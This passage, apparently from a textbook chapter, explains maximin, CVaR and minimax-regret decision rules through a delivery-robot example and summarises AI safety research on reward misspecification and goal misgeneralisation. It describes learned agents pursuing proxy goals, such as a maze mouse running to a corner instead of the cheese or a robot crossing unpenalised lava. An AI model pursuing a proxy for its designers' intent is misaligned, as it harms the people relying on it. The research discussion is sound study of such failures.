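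*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes maximin as an extreme form of risk aversion. The paper calls the rule "minimax cost" because it works with costs instead of payoffs. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−kz), where z is the payoff and a larger k means more aversion to bad outcomes. With the robot's estimate, Continue is best for k below about 0.012, Creep past is best between about 0.012 and 0.195, and Stop is best above that. As k grows without limit, the worst state determines the choice, however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero.

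If the robot uses maximin, it counts caution twice, because the payoffs already include the designer's attitude to gambles. Her payoff of −100 means that she would give up a prompt delivery only if the chance of driving at an animal were above 3 in 13, but a robot using maximin gives it up even when the chance is one in a million. Maximin makes more sense for a designer who has no idea whether the chance is one in a million or one in two.

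### Which states count

The robot stops because "animal" is on its list. Without the animal column, the worst payoffs would be −30, 6 and 0, and it would creep past. Without the debris column too, they would be 30, 24 and 0, and it would continue at normal speed.

Splitting "animal" into six kinds changed the equal-weights answer, but it doesn't change the maximin answer, because six copies of a column have the same minimum as one. The maximin answer can change when somebody adds or removes an extreme state.

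Adding a disaster can even make the robot take more risks. Suppose the designer adds a state in which a van has mounted the kerb and will crush the robot whatever it does, with payoffs of −500 for Continue, −501 for Creep past and −502 for Stop. Continue now has the best worst-case payoff, so the robot drives at full speed towards a possible animal because Continue scores one point more than the next-best option if the van hits. Anderson and Zachary make the general objection that when every option does badly in one scenario, the rule picks the least bad option there, even if it is only slightly better in that scenario and much worse in others.

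The designer will want to remove the van from the list, and the natural reason is that it is too improbable to matter. So she still has to judge probability, but more crudely, with each state counting either fully or not at all.

Anderson and Zachary also show that maximin's choice may depend on only a few states. Suppose the robot can choose any speed v from 0 to 5 km/h, and its payoff is −25 + 11v if the object is harmless, −6v if it is debris and −20v if it is an animal. The harmless case is the worst at low speeds, because the parcel is late, and the animal case is the worst at higher speeds. Maximin picks the speed at which these two payoffs are equal, which is about 0.8 km/h, where both are about −16. The payoff for debris at that speed is about −5, so the designer could double her estimate of the damage from debris without changing the robot's speed. If she doubled her estimate of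 the harm to an animal, the speed would fall to about 0.5 km/h.

When a decision consists of n adjustable quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice, provided that the cost functions are quasiconvex and the solution is unique. With one quantity, such as speed, the limit is two scenarios. The limit doesn't hold for all-or-nothing choices. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three possible projects in which all five scenarios help determine the choice.

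Their practical example comes from the British electricity system. In 2015 its operator, National Grid, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It priced each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, and considered five main scenarios and fourteen variations, such as a harsher winter. It used minimax regret, to which the n + 1 result also applies. The two most extreme variations alone determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. The other seventeen scenarios, including all five main ones, could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts was still worried about how extreme those two scenarios were.

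Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use these rules largely exchange the problem of choosing probabilities for that of choosing extreme scenarios. Their suggested compromise is to let planners state what little they do know about the probabilities, and then take the worst case over all the probabilities that fit. Suppose the robot's designer will say only that the object is at least as likely to be harmless as to be an animal. The worst probabilities she then allows for Creep past are one half for each, which gives an expected payoff of 2. The worst for Continue is −35, and Stop remains at 0. The robot should therefore creep past, so one weak statement about probability is enough to overturn the maximin answer. (Info-gap robustness, a later subject, also looks for worst cases within limits, which it draws around an estimate.)

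### The robot that met lava

A designer can also forget to say how bad something is. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, using a small simulated world named Lavaland. The paper shows in detail how a machine might apply a worst-case rule to something its designer never considered.

Lavaland is a grid of cells that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's route by the terrain it covers. She wants the robot to arrive quickly and to favour dirt over grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which she forgot to penalise. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive through the lava.

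The proposed robot treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably wrote something that works well on the training map:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the true-reward score of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map, and β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. The training map has no lava, so a candidate that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same training behaviour, and both remain plausible.

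An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every formula the designer might have written. The team used two approximations. One samples a limited number of formulas. The other finds the best behaviour for the written formula on the training map and treats it as a set of human demonstrations, assuming more demonstrations when the designer is more trusted.

The robot then draws a sample of candidate rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the short route takes four steps including one through lava, and the long route takes eight steps around it. Three equally likely candidates add 2, 0 and −10 points for the lava cell. The short route scores −2, −4 or −14, and the long one scores −8. On average the short route is better, at about −6.7, but its worst score is −14, so the cautious robot goes round. Averaging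 would have wasted the information about uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with a single average reward function. (A robot can take the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each step, a difference that matters for longer plans.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which a robot entered lava in four versions of the problem. They report the results in a bar chart without exact figures. In one of the two simpler versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain. In the other, it had two sensors that gave matching readings in training but different readings for lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, while the literal robot entered it much more often.

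In the two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava, and each cell produced a list of 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the designer's formula used those numbers directly, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simple versions. When the formula used the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, every robot did worse.

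The classifier had to put each lava cell into one of its three categories, and with many lava cells on a map, there was a good chance that it labeled at least one as "target". The literal robot then had a reason to drive into that cell. The cautious robot also had a harder inference to make. It had to find a reward function that explained the designer's choice in terms of the classifier's labels, and work out how uncertain that function was. Finding the function was much easier with the raw numbers.

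The closed-set problem applies here too. Once the classifier has labelled lava as a target, the robot has lost much of the information it needed to be careful, and applying a worst-case rule afterwards can't fully restore it. For maximin to protect the robot, the designer has to give the robot the raw measurements or a reliable "unknown" flag.

### Choosing the zero point

In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a flaw in their method. Adding the same amount to every route's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which route scores highest under that candidate, so each candidate's zero point is usually arbitrary. Such shifts can still change which route a worst-case rule picks, though they don't change which has the highest expected reward. If one route is set to zero under every candidate, a worst-case agent will choose it unless some other route is better under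 all of them.

The same thing happens in the delivery robot's table if its designer measures each payoff relative to one of the acts.

| Act set to zero in every state | Worst for Continue | Worst for Creep past | Worst for Stop | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | −6 | −30 | Continue |
| Creep past | −80 | 0 | −24 | Creep past |
| Stop | −100 | −20 | 0 | Stop |

Maximin always picks whichever act is set to zero in every state, because each other act in the table does worse in at least one state and so has a worst payoff below 0. The original table sets Stop to 0 in every column, so maximin had to pick it.

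The original answer can still be right if the payoffs are on a common scale across the states, because the designer then can't subtract 30 from one column and add 100 to another. But she has to assume that the zeros are literally equal, so that stopping in front of a paper bag is exactly as good as stopping in front of a tortoise. Expected utility doesn't need this assumption, because shifting a whole column changes every act's total by the same amount.

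In Lavaland, the team compared three zero points for scoring routes. Setting the robot's starting position to zero tends to keep it where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the average training behaviour to zero makes it fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training. The third option scores each route against all the other routes available. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map that a familiar kind of route usually still existed. The team expected the right choice to depend on the case. A robot in a completely unfamiliar place might be better off staying where it is.

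### Avoiding good things too

The Lavaland robot avoids unfamiliar things because they are bad under some plausible reward function, even though it has no evidence that they are actually bad. This applies to good things too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold". They hoped that later systems would use uncertainty about the reward function to decide when to question the designer.

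In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of avoiding unfamiliar terrain. A person steered a simulated robot through a part of a village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt. The robot then had to cross areas with mud. A standard learning method gave mud a weight of zero and grass a negative weight, so it ranked mud, which it had never seen, above grass. On three test journeys, the robot spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud. With the better of two cautious versions of the method, it spent 6%, 0% and 0%.

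On the second journey, the cautious robot's route was 431 units long, about 61% longer than the standard one's 267. It would have been just as long if the mud had been perfectly firm. On the other two journeys, the cautious robot's route was about 5 or 6% longer.

These results are weaker evidence about worst-case planning than they seem, because neither version of the method assumed the worst about mud. The method assigns a terrain the lowest possible weight, −2, only if the robot's uncertainty about that terrain reaches 0.99, a threshold the team chose. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 in one version and 0.797 in the other, so both used average weights instead, −0.69 and −1.25. They still avoided mud because the range of weights they considered, from −2 to 1, was mostly below the weight of asphalt. The robot also received perfect terrain labels from the simulator, so it could identify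 mud.

Some researchers want an agent to be averse to novelty in general. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) analyse an idealised learner whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which allows for a possible reward of −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a great deal to lose. The agent still maximises expected utility, so its caution comes from the possible large loss rather than from a worst-case rule. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will eventually do about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. However, it explores only through its mentors, so finding a high reward may depend on one of them going near it.

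### Between the worst case and the average

A designer may want to give bad outcomes extra weight without basing the decision on the worst one alone. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this by averaging the payoff over only the worst share of cases, such as the worst 20%. With a share of 100%, CVaR equals the expected payoff, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst-case payoff.

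In the robot's table, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, the worst 20% of cases for Creep past consist of the 2% with animals, the 2% with debris and 16% with harmless objects. Their average payoff is (0.02 × (−20) + 0.02 × 6 + 0.16 × 24) / 0.20, or 17.8.

| Share of worst cases averaged | Continue | Creep past | Stop | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.2 | 22.8 | 0 | Continue |
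| 20% | 11.0 | 17.8 | 0 | Creep past |
| 4% | −65.0 | −7.0 | 0 | Stop |

Continue is best when the share is above about 43%, Creep past when it is between about 5% and 43%, and Stop when it is below that. Unlike maximin, CVaR accounts for how probable the bad states are, so the van on the pavement would have little influence if its probability were one in a billion. But CVaR needs those probabilities, and the designer turned to maximin to avoid needing them. She must also choose the share.

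The difference between average and worst-case outcomes also matters for AI agents that carry out tasks for users. *TAP* (2026) trains and tests such agents on harmless requests in which a hidden state determines whether the agent is in a safe world or a risky one. A shortcut earns more on average because the risky world is rare, but its worst outcomes are much worse than those of the careful path. An agent trained only on average reward would take the shortcut.

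### Teaching a machine to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) investigated whether an agent could learn to be cautious on its own. Their first test, now mainly of historical interest, used handwritten digits. The agent sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points. The team thought of it as asking for help, but the agent was not given that interpretation. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent was shown pictures of clothing and letters, for which no digit was a sensible answer. An ordinary neural network trained to predict rewards chose the eleventh action on fewer than 2% of the clothing images.

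The cautious agent relies on 2,000 networks trained on the same digits from different random starting points. Their predictions agree on digits and on the eleventh action's reward of 0.25. They were not trained on boots, so their predictions differ on which digit would earn the point for a picture of a boot. The agent uses these differing predictions in place of a probability distribution over reward functions.

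To turn that into behaviour, the team used the k-of-N rule, which Chen and Bowling introduced in 2012. The procedure draws N networks at random, scores the agent's current policy with each, and adjusts the policy to do better on the k networks that gave it the lowest scores. It then repeats this with N new networks. If k equals N, this is ordinary averaging. If k is 1 and N is large, it is close to maximin. For values of k in between, it approximates CVaR for the worst k/N of cases, and the approximation improves as N grows.

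The most cautious agent used k = 1 and N = 20. When it considered each image alone, it took the safe action on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it tried to label resembled digits, such as O, S and Z. It took the safe action on only 2% of real digits.

When the agent had to find one policy for all the clothing images together, it took the safe action on only 29% of them, and on about 6% of letters. This is because a network now counts as one of the worst only if the rewards it predicts are low across the whole collection. For example, suppose one network predicts that answering "3" earns 1 point for a boot and nothing for a shirt, and a second network predicts the reverse. If the agent considers the boot alone, the worst case for answering "3" is 0, so the safe 0.25 is better. If it considers both images together, answering "3" averages 0.5 under either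 network, so the agent guesses.

The right version for a delivery robot depends on whether its mistakes can offset one another. Delays may average out over a day, but a prompt delivery on one street doesn't help an animal injured on another. A designer who cares about each animal therefore has a reason to judge every flag separately.

The agent also needed enough data to learn caution. In a further experiment, the team added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits. Lowering k no longer made the agent more cautious on the novel images, because the networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that the eleventh action was dependable. With 10% of the digits, lowering k made the agent more cautious again, and the effect was even stronger than with the full set. An inexperienced agent may therefore be unable to protect itself by assuming the worst, because it doesn't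 yet know which act is safe.

Harder versions removed the obvious safe action or changed its value. In one, asking for help earned a small reward when a signal showed help was available, and a penalty when it wasn't. When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it on clothing images much more often than the others did. They never asked when it wasn't. Their caution also made them do worse on familiar images. When the most cautious agent judged each digit alone and help was available, it labelled 84% of digits correctly, compared with 99% for the averaging agent, and asked for help with about 10%.

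The last test was a driving game on a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earned a point for each space forward and lost points for entering a ditch or hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. In the test they appeared on the road, and the car could go faster than its range of vision allowed for. The agents that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

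They did so because some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the ditch to the road. If none had, even the most cautious agent would have had no reason to slow down. So the random starting points of the networks determine which bad possibilities the agent considers, much as a designer's choice of scenarios would. The method also assumed that the agent knew exactly how its actions would move the car, and was unsure only about rewards.

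Two of the team later applied the same rule to a simulated plant-watering robot in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025). The robot received feedback in only half of a room, where it learned to water ordinary plants and leave cacti dry. The other half contained new kinds of plant. Without the cautious rule, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, as often as it watered ordinary plants, probably because that kind's numerical code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. With the rule set to k = 1 and N = 10, it watered that kind about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16 to 29% more.

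The milder setting of k = 5 and N = 10 cut the watering of that plant by almost as much, so most of the benefit did not require assuming anything close to the worst case. However, the baseline figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0 waterings, and the robot hardly ever watered the other new kinds anyway. The experiment also counted waterings without scoring whether the new plants needed water, so it could not show the loss from leaving a thirsty plant unwatered, which is the same kind of loss as passing up the pot of gold.

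### Caution that fades with evidence

A fixed k/N, like a fixed share in CVaR, keeps the agent equally cautious after one flag and after a thousand. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), the agent instead plans for the worst within a range of possible models that shrinks as it learns. The agent measures its remaining uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain.

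When there is one good and one bad outcome, they prove that this is the same as CVaR. If the agent estimates the probability of the bad outcome as q and allows for a probability as high as p, planning for p means averaging over the worst q/p of cases. If "harmless" and "animal" were the robot's only states, the earlier record of 100 checked flags would give a 2% chance of an animal, with an upper limit of about 7%. Planning for that limit means averaging over the worst 29% of cases, and Continue and Creep past both score about 20.9. With 1,000 flags, the limit falls to about 3% and the share rises to 67%. Continue is then clearly better, scoring 26.1 to Creep past's 22.7. A designer could therefore set the share from the amount of evidence instead of picking it by feel.

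Ganguly and Křetínský illustrate their method with a bridge that an agent can sprint or crawl across. Sprinting loses 1 point, crawling loses 20, reaching the far side earns 100, and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting leads to a fall if conditions are hostile. Under their method, the agent sprints only once it is about 98.3% confident that conditions are benign. Ordinary expected utility gives exactly the same threshold. If α is the agent's confidence, sprinting is worth 1,100α − 1,001 and crawling is worth 80, so the two are equal at α = 1,081/1,100. The method's additional caution lowers the value of both acts equally around that point, so it doesn't change the choice. Ganguly and Křetínský note that this is special to symmetrical cases like the bridge, and they haven't yet tested the method on a large scale.

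Ganguly and Křetínský also address a weakness in some other worst-case methods, which only adjust the probabilities of outcomes the agent already considers possible. In their five-state example, the agent gives a fall from a cliff zero probability and calculates an expected value of 57.5. A method of that kind lowers the value only to −3.4, because it can't assign any probability to the fall. Ganguly and Křetínský let the imagined opponent shift probability to any state on the list, with shifts between more distant states counting as larger changes, and the value drops to −345. This protects an agent that is overconfident about a state it knows of, but not one whose designer left the cliff off the list.

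## Does minimising regret give a better balance?

Maximin stops the robot in front of every unknown object because it compares only the worst payoffs and leaves out the deliveries lost by stopping for paper bags. Leonard Savage made a related objection in 1951. Lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, quote him calling the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and saying that it can make an agent behave as if it knew nothing, however much evidence it has gathered.

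To illustrate the complaint, suppose the robot has a heat sensor that tells animals from everything else 99.9% of the time, and that it creeps past unless the sensor reports an animal. It will still creep past one animal in a thousand, so its average payoff in the "animal" state is −0.02. Stopping guarantees 0. Maximin therefore still picks Stop, and would do so with any sensor that sometimes missed an animal.

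### The regret table

Savage's alternative measures each act against the best the agent could have done:

regret of an act in a state = best payoff available in that state − payoff of the act in that state

Minimax regret then picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. In the robot's table, the best payoffs are 30 for a harmless object (from Continue), 6 for debris (from Creep past) and 0 for an animal (from Stop). Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

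| Act | Harmless | Debris | Animal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Creep past | 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Stop | 30 | 6 | 0 | 30 |

Under minimax regret, the robot creeps past the object and scores at most 20 points below the best it could have done, whatever the object is. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a minimax-regret choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal". If the earlier probability estimate is right, creeping earns only 3.44 fewer points per flag than continuing.

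A robot following the rule would also use the heat sensor, because creeping past only when the sensor reports no animal reduces its largest regret from 20 to about 6.

Stopping has a regret of 30 because the robot loses a prompt delivery when the object is harmless. That loss doesn't affect the maximin choice, which depends only on each action's worst payoff, and for Stop that is 0. Under minimax regret, the choice depends on how much deliveries are worth. The robot would stop if all the payoffs in the harmless column were less than two thirds of their present size, and would continue at full speed if they were more than about 17 times their present size. So the rule favours the middle course here only because the possible losses on each side are of similar size.

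Measuring payoffs against the best in each column also removes two oddities of maximin. The van that crushes the robot whatever it does has payoffs of −500, −501 and −502, which give regrets of only 0, 1 and 2, so it no longer determines the choice. Adding the same amount to every payoff in a column leaves the regrets unchanged, so the column's zero point no longer matters. Anderson and Zachary consider this useful for planners. For example, the future cost of building hydrogen networks for home heating is hard to estimate, but it cancels out of the regrets because it is the same whatever electricity capacity a planner buys today.

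They also compared the two rules on random problems with three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under the worst-case rule and 0.3286 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely could do no better than 0.325, so minimax regret made up most of the difference without using the probabilities. Its advantage shrinks when one scenario is very unlikely, because it treats that scenario the same as the others. Like maximin, it can also depend heavily on a few extreme scenarios.

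### Regret that nobody feels

Some of the literature treats regret as a feeling. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, points out that a person can regret a choice only if they later learn that another would have been better. In his version of the rule, an act has regret in a state only if the person can tell, from what they have learned afterwards, that some alternative would have been at least as good in every state still possible and better in at least one.

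This would change the robot's choice. Continue and Creep past each have a payoff that differs from state to state, so the robot could work out afterwards what the object was. Stop has a payoff of 0 in every state, so a robot that stops and sees only its payoff can't tell whether it stopped for a bag or a tortoise, and can't be sure that either of the other acts would have been better. Stopping therefore has a regret of 0, and the robot always stops.

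Bonanno reviews experiments in which people prefer options that keep them from learning what they gave up. Avoiding that knowledge would be a bad reason for a machine to stop, because the customer's parcel is late whether or not anyone finds out about the bag. A designer should therefore use Savage's version, in which regret is a difference between payoffs.

### Choosing at random

The robot can reduce its largest average regret further by choosing at random between creeping past and stopping. If it creeps past with probability q, its average regret is 30 − 24q when the object is harmless and 20q when it is an animal. These are equal at q = 30/44, or about 0.68, where both are about 13.6. The average regret for debris is then about 1.9. No other mixture of actions lowers the largest average regret any further, including those that sometimes continue at full speed.

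*Identification and statistical decision theory* notes that randomising has this benefit for minimax regret in general. Randomising does not help under maximin in the robot's case, because any chance of creeping past an animal brings the worst average payoff below 0.

The figure of 13.6 is an average over the random draw. If the robot draws "creep past" and the object is an animal, the regret is still 20, so someone who cares about a single encounter may see little point in randomising. The case for randomising is stronger for a fleet. Suppose a new kind of packaging litters a city and sets off the flag on a thousand robots in one morning. Splitting their responses limits the total loss, because if they all respond the same way, they may all be wrong.

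Manski makes this argument about a health planner who has to divide patients between treatments A and B without knowing which is better. Minimax regret gives B to the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where U and L are the highest and lowest average results that each treatment might have. The numerator is the most by which B could beat A. If the robot could only creep past or stop, creeping could be better by up to 24 points and stopping by up to 20, so it should creep past 24/44 of the time, or about 55%. With Continue also available, the figure was 68%, although the robot never continues in either case.

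### An act that changes the choice without being chosen

The same effect can change the choice. Suppose the designer adds a fourth act, in which the robot turns back and fetches help. Its payoff is −60 if the object is harmless, because the robot has wasted a long trip and somebody's time, 0 if the object is debris, and 15 if it is an animal, because a person can move it to safety. The best payoff in the animal column rises from 0 to 15, so the regret of each original act in that column rises by 15.

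| Act | Harmless | Debris | Animal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 36 | 115 | 115 |
| Creep past | 6 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Stop | 30 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Fetch help | 90 | 6 | 0 | 90 |

Adding Fetch help switches the robot's choice from Creep past to Stop, even though fetching help is far from the best choice. Any payoff above 10 for fetching help when there is an animal would be enough to cause the switch. Yet Creep past still beats each of the other acts in a pairwise comparison. Against Stop alone, for example, its largest regret is 20 and Stop's is 24. It loses only when Stop and Fetch help are both available. The new act doesn't change the choice under the other two rules, which is still Continue for expected utility with the earlier estimate and Stop for maximin.

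Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option the agent doesn't choose should make no difference to its choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker principle that the rule does satisfy, under which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state should not change the choice among the others. For example, if fetching help scored 0 for an animal instead of 15, the robot would still creep past.

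It follows that adding a dominated option never changes the choice under minimax regret, as *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) points out. It can change people's choices, though. In an experiment the paper describes, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over six dollars in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people an ugly pen as well, 46% chose the good pen and only 2% the ugly one. Minimax regret can't produce this effect, because the ugly pen is worse than the good one in every state and so doesn't change the best available result.

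### Gaming the menu

Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit the rule's dependence on which options are available. They prove that if an act is strictly the best in at least one state, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. Every act in the robot's original table meets this condition, including driving on at full speed.

Their proof shows how to construct the new option. Suppose a manufacturer that wants its robots to continue at normal speed proposes a "sprint" mode, which supposedly has a payoff of 130 if the object is harmless and −100 otherwise. The best payoff for a harmless object is now 130, so the largest regret is 100 for Continue, 106 for Creep past, 130 for Stop and 106 for Sprint. Continue has the smallest of these, so the robot continues at normal speed, even if it is heading for an animal. The manufacturer never has to show that the sprint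 mode works, because the robot never uses it.

This matters for public planning, where firms propose the projects that a planner compares. Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret to help decide each year which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary give an invented example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs simply add up. The rule selects only Y when all three are available, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. A rival of the firm behind X could therefore block X by proposing Z, even though the planner would not build Z.

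As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring each act against the median payoff in a state instead of the best one, because a single extreme option affects the median less. The robot then creeps past on the original menu, and still does so after the designer adds either "fetch help" or "sprint". But adding two nearly identical versions of "fetch help" would shift the medians enough to make it stop. In the same way, a determined firm could change a decision by submitting two similar proposals.

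A complete remedy would require the probabilities that the designer wanted to avoid. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule ranks three or more acts by some continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets, and changes to one act never affect the ranking of two others, then the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities.

### A defence of menu dependence

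The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this objection "very serious" in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), Manski replies that Chernoff merely reported an intuition and never showed that minimax regret makes anyone worse off.

Manski's own principle, "respect for actuality", is that advice should help an agent do well in the choice it actually faces. A farmer deciding between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good profit, and does not care whether the decision would be consistent with one made from a different list of crops. Manski accepts any rule that avoids dominated acts, and considers minimax regret one of several reasonable options.

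The fetch-help case gives this defence some force. If a person can rescue the animal, a robot that creeps past it falls further short of the best outcome than it did when fetching help wasn't an option. Someone who cares about distance from the best outcome should expect a better option to change the comparison. The critic can answer that the robot isn't going to fetch help anyway, so the possible rescue is no reason to prefer stopping to creeping.

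Manski's reply is convincing for an agent whose menu is fixed, but it doesn't deal with gaming, where someone with an interest in the result writes part of the menu. The robot's designer also writes the menu herself, and has to decide whether reversing a metre, sounding a horn and calling the depot each count as an act. Minimax regret makes the robot's choice depend on how she lists the acts, just as equal weighting made it depend on how she divided up the states. She can at least remove each unchosen act in turn and see whether the robot's choice changes. If it does, she should examine the payoff that caused the change before trusting the result.

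### Using regret in training

Minimax regret can also guide the training of a machine. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. The menu then contains every possible policy, so nobody can manipulate it by proposing another one, as long as the machine's basic actions stay the same.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule against goal misgeneralisation, in which a machine keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. In the paper's example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.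 It then runs skilfully to the wrong place when the cheese is elsewhere.

Each maze layout is a level. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly may do badly on it by the standard of the true goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share after deployment, where β is larger. Let V(π; θ) be the average reward that policy π earns on level θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regret of the policy on that level is

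G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward. Real training stops short of the best possible result, and ε is the shortfall it tolerates. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the best policy there by more than βC, where C is the loss that pursuing the proxy can cause on a distinguishing level. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5. A mouse that ignores the cheese could then pass training and fall more than 0.45 short after deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the software tends to learn.

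The second theorem is about policies whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum. For any mixture of levels Λ, such a policy satisfies

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε

so it can fall at most ε short of the best policy, however common the unusual levels become. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is on, so some policy does the best thing on every level and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture. This is a demanding standard to reach, since being within ε on every level is harder than being within ε on average.

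The assumption that the policy can see its level matters for the delivery robot. A robot that sees only "unknown" can't do the best thing for bags, debris and animals alike, and its largest regret can't fall below 13.6 even if it randomises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to agents with incomplete information, but the guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

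### The maze experiments

To apply the idea, they used regret-based environment design, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the learner's regret is high, and the learner trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels.

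The team compared this with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels in three simulated games. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would collect more than it needed. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at 0% and 100%.

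With random levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10% of its training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The regret methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version was reliable at 1%, and some at lower percentages. The strongest version also edited levels to make similar ones and was given the exact best score for each. It was robust in all three games even at 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

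In the dish game, the team extended random training from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps, but at the lowest shares of distinguishing levels it still did worse than most of the regret methods had done after 200 million. For the same number of steps, regret training took about twice as much computing time, 80 minutes instead of 40. The dish game was biased towards the wrong goal, though, because the mouse received the dish's position through six input channels and the cheese's through only one. When both had one channel, random training was fairly robust too.

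Regret training still failed in several cases. When too small a share of levels were distinguishing, most versions didn't find enough of them to correct the mouse. When there were none and the edits couldn't create any, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to select. Even some of the better mice failed to reach the cheese in certain positions.

The key game exposed a different problem. To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible score on each level, and outside toy games nobody usually knows it. The practical versions used the highest score that the learner had ever achieved on the level. In levels with few chests, the mouse rarely got a high score by chance, so this estimate was too low and the regret looked smaller than it was. The version that edited levels then did worse than random training. (Estimating regret becomes harder still when an agent plans over many steps.)

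### What the trainer must be able to produce

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward there correctly reflects the true goal. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or be able to say which levels are distinguishing. In an additional experiment, they allowed the adversary's edits to move the cheese anywhere, and the method filled its training set with distinguishing levels even though the original training levels contained none.

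The adversary could do this because the simulator already had cheese that could be moved. If nobody has programmed tortoises into the delivery robot's simulator, no search will find one. The method can therefore help only with situations that the simulator can represent, including those the designer didn't think to emphasise. In Lavaland, the earlier grid world with the forgotten lava, the second assumption would have failed as well. Even if the adversary had put lava into the training maps, the designer's reward function didn't account for it, so it would have rewarded the robot for taking a short cut through the lava.

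### Why worst-case training fails

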